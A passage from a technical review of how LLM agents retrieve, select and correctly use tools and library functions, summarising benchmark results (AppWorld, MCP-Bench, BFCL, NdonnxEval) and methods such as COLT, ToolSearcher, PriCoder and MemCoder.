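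COLT trained on 90 labelled requests for AppWorld and 75 at a time for MCP-Bench. HYSET had the same examples, and the other methods had none. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran every step that needed a language model. The table shows results at k = 16, in percent, with the median number of model calls per request.

| Method | AppWorld: complete | AppWorld: recall | MCP-Bench: complete | MCP-Bench: recall | Model calls |
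|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.0 | 18.8 | 12.6 | 39.5 | 0 |
| bge-base | 2.0 | 19.0 | 27.2 | 67.6 | 0 |
| e5-base | 6.4 | 33.6 | 33.0 | 71.7 | 0 |
| Splitting the request | 3.5 | 41.7 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 1 |
| MCP-Zero | 0.0 | 23.4 | 24.3 | 63.8 | 1 |
| Graph-of-Skills | 9.6 | 36.6 | 24.3 | 53.6 | 0 |
| AnyTool, search stage only | 30.1 | 75.7 | 39.8 | 78.3 | 31 and 38 |
| COLT | 32.8 | 70.2 | 58.3 | 88.7 | 0 |
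| HYSET, simplified | 0.0 | 21.3 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 0 |

Only COLT and AnyTool completed a substantial share of the AppWorld requests. None of the other methods in the table passed 9.6%, though a version of Graph-of-Skills without the links proposed by a language model reached 11.9%. The difference between COLT and AnyTool on AppWorld could be chance, but COLT was clearly ahead on MCP-Bench.

AnyTool needs no labelled requests, but it took about five minutes per request. On AppWorld it used a median of 99,739 tokens, more than the entire catalogue. Zhang didn't test full exposure, which can't leave out a function and would fit in the model's context for both libraries. For a catalogue of a few hundred functions, a developer should try full exposure before building a hierarchy like AnyTool's.

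COLT completed 58.9% of AppWorld's normal test requests but only 17.1% of the harder ones, of which AnyTool completed 22.7%. On the 18 MCP-Bench tasks that needed three servers, COLT completed three and AnyTool five.

HYSET's collapse is weak evidence about its design. Zhang's version left out the feedback from running tasks, but that feedback added only half a point to completeness in Hong and colleagues' own tests. HYSET more likely collapsed because it was trained on fewer than 100 requests instead of 200,000, while the sets of functions it had to retrieve were much larger.

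### Which functions go missing

Zhang also classified the functions missing from incomplete AppWorld sets as targets or prerequisites. A target is a function whose output no other required function uses, like `delete_playlist`. A prerequisite supplies an input to another required function, like `login`.

Of the needed functions missing from COLT's first 16 results, 58% on AppWorld and 90% on MCP-Bench ranked between 17th and 50th. Showing the model more results, or reranking the first 50, could recover many of them.

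AnyTool finds the target function but stops searching too early. In 162 of its 241 incomplete sets, the main fault was a missing prerequisite of a function it had already found. Three quarters of its pools held fewer than 16 functions, so it had room for more. It might help to follow links from each function found to the functions that supply its inputs, though Zhang didn't test this.

When direct search and Graph-of-Skills return an incomplete set, they have usually missed the target function itself. This was the main fault in 284 of the 338 incomplete sets from bge-base. Adding prerequisites afterwards can't fix this, because the search started from the wrong functions.

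Splitting the request raised bge-base's recall on AppWorld from 19.0% to 41.7%, but raised completeness by only 1.5 points. About half of the functions bge-base still missed were prerequisites of ones it had found. Developers can avoid some of these failures by always showing the model the login functions, which many tasks need but few requests mention.

### From complete sets to completed tasks

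Zhang tested whether completeness matters in practice by giving 60 AppWorld tasks to the benchmark's official agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent attempted each task once with exactly the required functions and once with the first 16 functions COLT retrieved.

| COLT's 16 functions | Tasks | Succeeded with COLT's functions | Succeeded with the required functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 21 | 21 | 20 |
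| Incomplete | 39 | 2 | 26 |

The agent always succeeded when the set was complete, with no visible harm from the extra functions, and almost always failed when the set was incomplete. It also wasted steps, taking a median of 32 across all 60 tasks with COLT's functions, compared with 19 with the required ones.

Tasks weren't randomly assigned to the groups with complete and incomplete sets. Those with complete sets were evidently easier, because the agent solved 95% of them when given the required functions, compared with 67% of the others. But difficulty can't explain the fall from 26 successes to 2 on the same 39 tasks. A stronger reason for caution is that the agent couldn't search again. An agent with tool search could notice that it lacked a token and look for a login function, so an incomplete first search would probably reduce its success rate less.

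The retrieval results also have limits. The embedding models were small, and larger ones do better on ToolRet, so the low scores for direct search and splitting may not hold for the best current retrievers. One model did all the navigating for AnyTool, and GatewayBench found that a weaker model hurts discovery more than full exposure. That model also saw only the names of apps and servers in the hierarchy, without descriptions. Zhang also left out AnyTool's second attempts, which contributed a lot to its original results and might have recovered missing prerequisites.

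### Agents that search more than once

ToolSearcher, from Dai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSearcher*, trains a model to search for up to eight rounds, with five results in each, and then choose a set. The training uses reinforcement learning, and its rewards follow the progress of a search:

1. The model makes five attempts at each training request.
2. A search earns credit only if it brings up a required tool for the first time in that attempt, and it earns more if the other attempts tended to miss that tool.
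3. The final choice earns credit only if the searches had found every required tool, so the model doesn't learn to guess names it hasn't seen.

For the first 30% of the training data, the model searches within one category at a time, so it has to learn to distinguish between many similar tools.

On StableToolBench, a more stable version of ToolBench, training raised the share of requests for which Qwen2.5-7B chose exactly the labelled set of tools from 4.6% to 27.8%. The untrained model's searches had already brought up 72.4% of the required tools, but it mostly failed to select them. Training lowered the share found to 68.0%, so better searching doesn't explain the gain.

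On AppWorld, which wasn't part of the training, the share of required functions that the search found rose from 42.8% to 69.7%. When GPT-5-mini wrote programs with the selected functions, it completed 33.4% of tasks, up from 13.3%.

Dai and colleagues also tested larger models without special training. GPT-5.5 chose exactly the labelled set for 33.6% of the StableToolBench requests, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 38.8%, the highest share of any model. These figures probably understate how often the models chose a usable set, because ToolBench's labels leave out many equivalent tools.

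Arcade's deployed system relies on the agent to split a request into tasks. The agent can describe several tasks in one search and gets five tools for each. A first stage combines BM25 with embeddings, and a reranker reorders the best candidates. Arcade trained both on examples of tasks and the tools that accomplish them. Ranking takes a median of 131 milliseconds and requires no language model calls beyond the agent's own.

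Across all of ToolRet, this system had a completeness at 10 of 45.2%, compared with 28.8% for BM25 in the same set-up. In Partee and colleagues' office tasks with Codex, its first search was complete 93% of the time. Those sessions searched only 100 tools, while ToolRet has more than 44,000. The agent had also split the work into separate descriptions, whereas each ToolRet request was submitted as a single query.

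In the remaining sessions, the first search missed 24 required calls, and Partee and colleagues attribute only one of those misses to the ranking. They therefore see more room for improvement in how agents describe their tasks than in the ranking, at least for a catalogue of this size.

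## Choosing among the retrieved functions, or none of them

A retriever gives the model a list of candidates, and the model still has to pick the right ones. A longer list is more likely to contain them, but it also offers more wrong functions to pick by mistake.

### How many functions to show

The hit rate, which is how often the first k results include a right function, can mislead when used to choose k, because picking functions at random also produces hits. If a request needs one function, 16 tools picked at random will include it 16/257 ≈ 6% of the time in MCP-Bench's catalogue of 257 tools, but 80% of the time in a catalogue of 20.

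Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, correct for this with a measure called bits-over-random. If P_obs is the retriever's hit rate and P_rand the hit rate of random picks, then

bits-over-random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand).

For a catalogue of N functions, of which R are right,

P_rand = 1 − C(N − R, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one right function, P_rand is simply k/N. A score of 0 means the retriever did no better than chance, and each further bit means it did twice as well. A retriever with a hit rate of 90% at k = 16 scores 3.9 bits in the catalogue of 257 tools and only 0.2 bits in the catalogue of 20.

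Even a perfect retriever can't score more than −log₂ P_rand, and this ceiling falls as k grows. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team at Meta, describes searches of 11,314 newsgroup posts in which any post on the query's topic counted as right, about 572 per query. With 100 results, BM25 had a hit rate of 100%, but random picks would have reached about 99%, so BM25 scored 0.01 bits. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions from these results got 66% right with ten posts and 50% with 100. Each figure comes from only 50 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

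Repantis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a catalogue of 58 tools, four of which suit the task. The ceiling is 1.7 bits if the model sees five tools, 0.3 bits if it sees 20 and zero if it sees all 58. They advise developers to stop adding tools once the ceiling drops below about 0.1 bits. This limit is very loose, since it allows 27 tools in their example and, if a request needs only one tool, 239 of the 257 in MCP-Bench.

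They also argue that low ceilings explain why agents struggle to choose tools. But the score measures how much the retriever narrows the choice, not how well the model then chooses. Showing the model every tool always scores zero, yet GPT-5.4 completed most of GatewayBench's tasks that way.

The correction is also unnecessary when measuring completeness, because 16 random picks would contain all six functions required for a median AppWorld task only about once in 1.5 billion tries.

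The later paper trains a small program to choose k for each request rather than recommending a fixed value. The program goes through the ranked list from the top and decides after each function whether to continue. If the right function is among the k it has read when it stops, it receives a reward of log₂(N/k), where N is the number of functions in the catalogue, minus a small penalty for each step. With a catalogue of 500 functions, the reward before the penalty is 7.4 bits for a list of three that contains the right function, but only 2.3 bits for a list of 100.

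The table compares this program with the best fixed k in four of the tests. BFCL is a widely used collection of function-calling tests, which Patil, Mao and colleagues describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). MetaTool is another test set.

| Test | Retriever | Learned: average k | Learned: hit rate (%) | Best fixed k | Fixed: hit rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, 370 functions | BM25 | 7.4 | 90.3 | 50 | 90.8 |
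| BFCL, 370 functions | Embeddings | 1.4 | 85.0 | 5 | 97.5 |
| ToolBench, 50 candidates | Embeddings | 4.4 | 61.9 | 20 | 77.3 |
| MetaTool, 100 candidates | BM25 | 80.7 | 96.2 | 50 | 83.7 |

With BM25 on BFCL, the program found nearly as many correct functions as a fixed list of 50 did, while showing about a seventh as many candidates. With the better retriever, it stopped too early and found far fewer than it would have by showing five every time. On MetaTool, where word matching helped little, it showed most of the candidates.

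Repantis and colleagues then gave the BFCL lists from BM25 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made it choose exactly one function for each of 120 requests. They retrained the program for this test, and it produced shorter lists.

| Functions shown | Right one shown (%) | Chosen when shown (%) | Chosen overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| 2.2 on average (learned) | 76.9 | 93.1 | 71.7 |
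| 5 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 73.3 |

The paper emphasises that Claude chose more accurately from the shorter, learned lists (93.1%) than from fixed lists of five functions (87.1%). But these percentages cover different requests, because the lists of five also contained the right function for some harder ones. Overall, the lists of five led to the right choice more often, by about two requests in 120. On the 23 requests where the right function ranked second to fifth, Claude chose correctly about 11 times with the learned lists and 14 times with the lists of five.

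Extra functions sometimes misled Claude. On the 78 requests where BM25 ranked the right function first, Claude chose a different one four times when given five functions. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the pool combines functions written for separate questions, including `calc_area_triangle`, `calculate_triangle_area` and `calculate_area`, and the scoring accepts only one for each request.

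Five results from a good retriever are a reasonable start for requests that need one function. Tasks that need several functions call for a longer list. In Zhang's AppWorld test, a list of 16 did no visible harm as long as it was complete, meaning it contained every function the task needed. A developer can measure completeness on real requests at several list lengths and choose the shortest length beyond which completeness barely rises.

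Another option is to change the list as the task proceeds, and *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) proposes showing only the tools needed at the current step. For example, an agent asked to find an email and draft a reply needs tools for searching, reading and drafting, but a retriever will probably also return the tools for sending and archiving. Hiding the sending tool would also stop the agent from sending the reply when the user asked for a draft, but a mistake about what the step needs would hide the right tool.

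### Functions that look alike

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, tested the effect of adding similar functions, whereas GatewayBench added only unrelated tools. They took 200 BFCL requests, which had an average of 2.7 mostly unrelated functions each. One language model wrote variations on each request, and another wrote functions to answer those variations. Removing duplicates of the original functions left about three similar functions added per request.

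Accuracy fell for all nine models, by between 1% and 8%. Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 97.5% to 96.5%, and the much smaller Granite3.1-8B from 94.5% to 87.0%. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. Choosing the wrong function caused between 23% and 56% of the new failures, depending on the model. In many of the others, the model chose the right function but gave it the wrong arguments, so similar functions can cause argument errors as well as wrong choices.

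Some of these failures look harmless. When asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League, one model called a function that returns the whole league table instead of one that returns a single team's position. The table contains the answer, but the benchmark counts the call as wrong.

Models can give the right function's description the most attention in a crowded prompt and still choose another function. *Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the context contributes to the model's next token. When models chose wrongly on BFCL, the right function still received the most attention 80% of the time, compared with 21% by chance. Moving or repeating its description in the prompt fixed at most 23% of the failures, while intervening inside the model, at the stage where it turns this information into a choice, fixed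 59% to 91%.

Chen also used the attention scores to select the function directly, which raised accuracy on BFCL by 11.9 points in tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The method needs access to a model's internals, which users of closed models don't have. Those users can still change the function descriptions. Chen's prompt repairs only moved or repeated text, so they didn't test whether better wording helps.

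Better tool names and descriptions help with some selection errors more than others. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. A model may choose a similar tool, such as `send_sms` instead of `send_email`. It may choose an unrelated one, such as `create_user` when the user wants to delete an account. Or it may write a plausible name that isn't on the list, because it follows naming patterns from its training. A clearer description should help most with similar tools. For invented names, a developer can try renaming the tool to match the name the model tends to write.

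*Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-Editors* (2025) lists common faults in descriptions, including ambiguous wording, overlap between tools and missing guidance on when to use each one. The following pair has all three:

```
resize_image:    Changes the size of an image.
make_thumbnail:  Makes a smaller version of an image.
```

Both descriptions are true, and both seem to fit a request to make a picture half as wide. A better pair states the difference:

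```
resize_image:    Changes an image to exactly the width and height given,
                 stretching it if necessary. To keep its proportions,
                 use make_thumbnail.
make_thumbnail:  Shrinks an image to fit within the width and height given,
                 keeping its proportions. For exact dimensions,
                 use resize_image.
```

But the cross-references give the two descriptions more words in common, which makes them harder to separate with a word-matching search. The developer can avoid this by leaving the cross-references out of the text used for search.

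Language models can do this rewriting. *JTPRO* (2026) applied an automatic method to 500 tools, 109 of which fell into 37 groups with similar names, such as those beginning with `get_user_`. The method changed 55 descriptions, lengthening them from 86 to 100 characters on average. The similarity between the two `get_ip_` tools, as measured by an embedding model, fell from 0.67 to 0.50. But only six of the 37 groups became more distinct, and lower similarity doesn't prove that a model will choose better.

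Rewriting function descriptions repeatedly may not be worth the effort. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) found that, in a deployed system, one rewrite by a language model, based on the system's wrong choices, achieved most of the available improvement. Developers should therefore collect real mistakes before editing, to see which descriptions need attention.

### Functions found but not called

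An agent can also find a function and never call it. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *MM-ToolSandBox*, which has 511 tools from 16 kinds of simulated app and 258 tasks involving pictures. In one task, the agent reads numbers from product images, works out quantities and fills a shopping cart. Agents find tools with a simple keyword search and call them from Python code.

Each task had one reference solution. The researchers measured what share of that solution's tools an agent's searches returned and what share the agent called.

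| Model | Expected tools found (%) | Expected tools called (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9 | 81.0 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.9 | 80.6 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 41.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 80.0 | 72.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.6 | 71.5 | 35.3 |
| GLM 4.6V | 70.4 | 66.9 | 19.0 |

The three models that found the most tools found 87% to 88% of the expected ones and called 81% to 83%. They missed more of the expected tools while searching than they found but did not call.

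Many tasks have several valid solutions, so the gap of 4 to 7 points between finding the expected tools and calling them is not an error rate. To message a friend, an agent might look up the number in the contacts or copy it from an earlier message. If the reference solution uses the contacts, an agent that finds the contact tool but copies the number loses credit for not calling a tool it didn't need. The scoring also gives full credit to an agent that calls every expected tool with the wrong arguments. Ma and colleagues treat the figures as agreement with one possible solution.

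Agreement with that path was also a poor predictor of success. The two Claude models found and called nearly the same share of tools, but Opus's completion rate was 15 percentage points higher. Kimi 2.6 called fewer of the expected tools than Sonnet but completed more tasks. In 70 of its 132 failures, Opus followed the right steps but used wrong information from a picture, so its low completion rate is mostly not due to tool choice.

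Ma and colleagues also merged the 511 tools into sets of 276, 165 and 30 larger ones that did the same jobs. The number of tools had no clear effect on success. With 30 tools instead of 511, GPT-5.4 took fewer steps (23.3 instead of 27.8), while Qwen3.5-397B took more (61.4 instead of 50.4). Merging similar tools probably just moves part of the decision into the arguments, where the model has to specify the operation.

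A model can call the right function and then ignore the result. Soni's *ToolFailBench* counts this failure separately from skipping a needed tool, making an unnecessary call, and inventing information after a call. A single success rate would not show which of these went wrong.

### When no function fits

Sometimes the retriever returns nothing suitable, and some requests need no function. The model should then answer directly, ask the user for missing details, search again or report that it can't help. Instead it may call an unsuitable function, invent one, or make up information that it needed a function to get.

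BFCL tests for this with irrelevance items. In an example that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reproduces, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only available function computes body mass index from weight and height. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), a model passes if it makes no call, whether it explains that the function doesn't apply or answers the question itself.

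EvalScope's *bfcl_v4* page lists 240 expert-written and 884 user-contributed irrelevance items in the current version of BFCL, which test whether the model refrains from calling a function. Only 16 items test whether it makes some relevant call, though a model that never calls anything also loses points in BFCL's other categories. A model can pass an irrelevance item by making up an answer, such as inventing today's temperature when a user asks for it, as long as it doesn't call a function.

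In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) closed this gap with requests that no model can answer without a particular tool, such as one for a building's current occupancy rate. They wrote two requests for each of 296 tools. The tested model had no tools in one test and only an unsuitable tool in the other. A language model then judged whether each response used the unsuitable tool or invented one.

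The main question was whether reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, makes such responses more common. The table shows the percentage of responses with an invented or unsuitable tool.

| Model | Version | No tool (%) | Unsuitable tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1 | 46.6 |
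| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 34.8 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to call tools directly | 41.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason before calling tools | 90.2 | 100.0 |

Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison because reasoning can be switched on and off in the same model. When no tool was available, reasoning added only four bad responses out of 296 for the smaller model and 11 for the larger one. Reasoning made a bigger difference when the smaller model had an unsuitable tool.

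The sharp rise in invented calls came from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Yin and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reasoning step, since the two trained versions differed only in that step. But the version that reasoned also learned the training task much better. Its score rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while the direct version reached only 0.28. Its greater tendency to call tools may therefore come partly from more successful training. Reasoning training on mathematics problems, without tools, also increased invented calls, so practice with tools can't be the whole cause.

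These were small open models, and the results may not hold for the strongest ones. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that irrelevant calls persist in frontier models, and that models made an average of 0.93 tool calls on simple questions that needed none. In one comparison, Gemini 3 scored 11.5% lower with tools than without. Models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers used tools 65% more than other open models. The closed frontier models used tools least, although they are also trained to reason, so reasoning training evidently doesn't have to cause overuse.

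Telling a model to use only the tools provided may not be enough. When Yin and colleagues gave the trained Qwen2.5-7B this instruction, its rate of bad responses without a tool fell only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the score on the original task from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that improving reliability unavoidably reduces capability, but two remedies tested on one model are too little evidence for that.

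Scoring can encourage bad calls as well. If a benchmark gives zero both for a wrong call and for declining, a model loses nothing by guessing. Suppose instead that a correct call earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong call costs c points. A model that is right with probability p should then call only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong call does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be at least 80% sure a call is right before making it. For a payment or a deletion, c could be 99, which raises the threshold to 99%. A developer could train a filter to estimate p and block calls below the threshold, but the estimate has to be accurate. Yin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, and the best one told correct responses from invented ones only a little over 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

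In tool calling, invented names are the easiest of these mistakes to catch, because the harness can compare each name with its list of tools before running anything. Code that imports libraries needs other checks. Comparing names doesn't catch an unsuitable tool called with valid arguments, so the harness should ask the user to confirm any call that could do lasting damage if it were wrong.

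## How far retrieved signatures make the code correct

A program can fail because the model never saw the right function, or saw it but misused it. An oracle experiment isolates misuse by giving the model documentation for exactly the functions a task requires.

In the Gorilla study, GPT-3.5 got about a third of its answers on one hub wrong even with the right document, though each answer needed only one call. Most programs need several functions that work together. Systems such as DocPrompting (2022) rely on retrieved documentation and are built on the assumption that a model can use a function once it has read about it. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption.

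### Two libraries the models didn't know

If a model learned a library in training, researchers can't tell whether a correct answer came from the documentation or the model's memory. A company's private library would be ideal for testing the effect of documentation, but researchers can rarely get one. Zhang and colleagues instead used ndonnx and numba-cuda, two public libraries first released in 2024. The first does calculations on arrays and builds models in ONNX, a shared format for neural networks. The second runs Python code on Nvidia's graphics processors.

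Five experienced programmers wrote the tasks. NdonnxEval has 169 tasks, which each need an average of 4.6 of the library's 179 functions. NumbaEval has 187, which each need an average of 6.7 of 725 functions. Each task has about nine tests. To check that the models didn't know the libraries, the researchers gave three small models the name of each function and asked for its signature. The best model exactly reproduced 0.2% of the ndonnx signatures and 7.3% of the numba-cuda ones.

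In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the oracle experiment on the same tasks with other models. The two teams share members, so this isn't an independent replication. The table gives pass@1, the percentage of tasks for which a single generated answer passes all the tests. The results for the first four models are from Zhang and colleagues, and those for the last three are from Li, Chen and colleagues.

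| Model | NdonnxEval: no documentation | NdonnxEval: oracle | NumbaEval: no documentation | NumbaEval: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.86 | 30.36 | 8.13 | 13.10 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 20.36 | 38.05 | 10.59 | 17.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.99 | 48.58 | 35.88 | 44.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.22 | 37.87 | 29.95 | 39.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 12.19 | 44.79 | 26.10 | 27.43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.26 | 51.48 | 52.94 | 53.48 |
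| GLM-4-Plus | 34.91 | 56.21 | 52.41 | 56.68 |

The documentation helped every model, but none passed 60% of the tasks in either set. A real retriever would usually do worse, since the oracle also identifies exactly which functions the task needs.

The models' scores without documentation look high for largely unfamiliar libraries. Zhang and colleagues found that a model can solve some tasks by writing the function itself in ordinary Python instead of calling the library.

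### Why NumbaEval gained so little

For Qwen3-32B, the documentation added 27 points on NdonnxEval but only half a point, or one task out of 187, on NumbaEval. Li and colleagues explain that many NumbaEval tasks contain strong hints in their wording and starter code, so a large model can solve them using its general knowledge of GPU programming. Error rates without documentation support this explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of three small models, 26% of calls to ndonnx named a function that doesn't exist, compared with 8% of calls to numba-cuda.

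The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on NumbaEval, but with different prompts and sampling settings. Oracle documentation added 8.9 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and 1.3 in Li and colleagues'. The half-point difference for Qwen3-32B is therefore weak evidence that documentation is useless for numba-cuda. But nearly half of the tasks still failed when the model had the documentation, so missing information can't be the main problem there.

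### Mistakes with the right page open

One NdonnxEval task asks for a function that multiplies every element of an array by a number. The prompt included the documentation for `asarray`, which converts ordinary data into the library's own `Array` type, and for `multiply`, which states that at least one input must be an `ndonnx.Array`. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B wrote, in essence:

```python
def apply_gain(x, gain):
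    return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)
```

The test passed in an ordinary array, and the program stopped with a type error. The correct version converts the input first:

```python
def apply_gain(x, gain):
    return ndonnx.multiply(ndonnx.asarray(x), gain)
```

The model had both functions and the rule that connects them, but it left out the conversion. In another task it called `ndonnx.where(y == 0)` although the signature in its prompt was `where(cond, a, b)`. Li and colleagues found a model that called `len(x)` on an ndonnx array, which doesn't support `len`, and then used `ndx.average`, which doesn't exist.

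All of these calls would work in NumPy. Its `multiply` accepts ordinary data, its `where` accepts a condition alone, its arrays have a length, and it has an `average` function. The models were probably writing NumPy code from memory and substituting the new library's name. If so, an unfamiliar library is especially risky when it differs from a well-known one only in small ways.

Other failures involve several functions. One task was to rescale each row of a table to run from 0 to 1 and fill any row of identical values with zeros. The model used `equal` to find the constant rows, `where` to replace their zero denominators and `divide` to rescale. Each function was a sensible choice, but `equal` produced a flat list with one entry per row, which didn't line up with the row-wise values the model combined it with, and the division gave invalid numbers.

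A model can also misunderstand the whole task. Asked to scale each row to a given mean, one model divided by the row's sum instead of its mean. For the row 1, 2, 3 and a target mean of 4, the right factor is 4 / 2 = 2, which gives 2, 4, 6. The model's factor would be 4 / 6, which gives a row with a mean of 1.33. This is a reasoning error that documentation of `sum` or `divide` would not prevent.

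Zhang and colleagues also measured how often such faults occurred. The figures are averages over three small models.

| Measure | NdonnxEval: no documentation | NdonnxEval: oracle | NumbaEval: no documentation | NumbaEval: oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions used (%) | 21.1 | 46.9 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| Calls to functions that don't exist (%) | 26.3 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 2.4 |
| Calls that break the signature (%) | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

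Documentation almost eliminated invented functions, but the models still used only about half of the functions they were given. That figure probably overstates the problem, because some tasks can be solved with fewer functions. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passed 52.6% of the NdonnxEval tasks while using 47.4% of the required functions, which suggests that some of its correct programs did not use every function labelled as required.

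### Training on synthetic exercises

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, PriCoder, trains the model on the library before anyone uses it. Private libraries come with few examples, so the model writes its own exercises:

1. The system picks one to five functions and shows the model their documentation. The model writes a task and a solution. A function that already appears in c accepted exercises has a weight of 1 / (c + 1)^0.7 in the draw, so one with nine exercises has a fifth of the weight of one with none.
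2. The system then shows the model two or three finished exercises and asks it to combine them into a more complex one.
3. It discards a solution that doesn't parse or that fails tests written by the model. A language model then rejects exercises that are unrealistic or whose solution doesn't match the task.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs of task and solution, with no documentation in the prompt.

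Combining exercises matters because a model tends to write easy exercises for a library it doesn't know. When the researchers simply asked DeepSeek-V3 for 200 exercises, 74% used fewer than four functions and 46% had obvious errors when run. The tests filter out most of the solutions that parse, with only 15% to 44% passing, depending on the model.

The table compares pass@1 for the three models that the team trained, on 20,000 exercises for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

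| Model | Tasks | No documentation | Oracle | Trained, no documentation | Trained, with oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | NdonnxEval | 20.4 | 38.1 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | NdonnxEval | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | NdonnxEval | 15.9 | 30.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | NumbaEval | 10.6 | 18.0 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | NumbaEval | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
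| Llama 3.1 8B | NumbaEval | 8.1 | 13.1 | 23.6 | 27.8 |

In five of the six rows, the trained model did better with no documentation than the original did with exactly the right pages. The trained models improved further when given those pages, so training doesn't replace retrieval.

The paper's headline gain is 13.5 to 31.7 points, but the upper figure is for pass@5, which counts a task as solved if any of five answers passes. The researchers drew ten answers per task and, when c of them were correct, computed

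pass@k = 1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k).

If two of ten generated answers are correct, one answer picked at random has a 20% chance of being correct (pass@1), and five have a 78% chance of including a correct one (pass@5). Training raised pass@1, the relevant measure for a user who gets one answer, by 13.5 to 27.8 points.

A control experiment shows that the models learned the library, not just the style of the tasks. After training on the numba-cuda exercises, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 23.6% on NdonnxEval, almost the same as before that training.

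The work for ndonnx took between 16 and 28 hours per model on a server with eight A100 GPUs, or 125 to 219 GPU-hours. Nearly all of that time went into writing and testing exercises; training took about 40 minutes. A team can reuse the exercises for another model. Training on exercises written by Qwen2.5-Coder 7B raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score from 24.6% to 53.2%. Fewer exercises may also be enough, since training on 1,000 raised DeepSeek-Coder's pass@5 on NdonnxEval from 33.3% to 50.6%.

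Training can slightly weaken a model's other skills. On two sets of general Python problems, the change in pass@1 ranged from a 6.4-point drop to a 0.4-point gain. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the largest model trained had 14 billion parameters, so the method's benefit for much stronger models is unknown.

### Keeping notes on past runs

MemCoder, the method of Li and colleagues, leaves the model unchanged and adds a memory that grows with use:

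1. A retriever finds documentation for the new task in the usual way.
2. The system adds what it has stored about those functions. For each function and each pair of functions that work together, it keeps one piece of working code and one guideline drawn from earlier mistakes. It also looks for similar past tasks.
3. The model writes a program and the system runs its tests.
4. If the program passes, the system stores the code. If it fails, a language model decides which function or combination was at fault and rewrites the guideline.

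The system ranks each memory of a past task by its similarity to the new task, multiplied by (p + 1) / (p + f + 2), where p and f count the successes and failures after earlier uses of that memory. This factor is 1/2 for a new memory and 4/6 for one with three successes and one failure.

In one NdonnxEval task, a model given only documentation called `greater_equal` on an unconverted value and got a type error. With MemCoder, the prompt included a guideline, drawn from an earlier failure, to convert raw inputs with `asarray` first, and the program passed.

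Across five models and three retrieval methods, MemCoder raised pass@1 by an average of 18.4 points over retrieval alone, with gains ranging from 2 to 40 points. With one retriever, GLM-4-Plus's score on NdonnxEval rose from 33.1% to 69.2%, above the 56.2% it reached with oracle documentation and no memory.

This comparison favours MemCoder, because it learned from the benchmark's own tests as it went through the tasks, while the systems it beat got no feedback. Two other memory methods with the same feedback did much worse, so MemCoder's design also matters. But Li and colleagues didn't compare it with the simplest use of tests, letting the model see the error and try again.

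Small models may also have been copying solutions to similar tasks. Without the memory of past tasks, Llama 3.1 8B's score on NumbaEval fell from 46.0% to 15.9%, while GLM-4-Plus's fell only from 71.1% to 68.5%. A small model might therefore gain less at a company whose tasks vary more than a benchmark's.

MemCoder is cheap to run. Over the 356 tasks, it added about 4.1 million tokens for GLM-4-Plus, which cost $2.84. It can update its memory after the user has received the answer, so the updates needn't cause a delay. Accuracy is a greater concern, because a manual check of 150 memory updates found that about a fifth of the judgements were wrong, with an error rate of 30% for guidelines about whole tasks. This is a good reason for a team to let its developers read and correct the stored notes.

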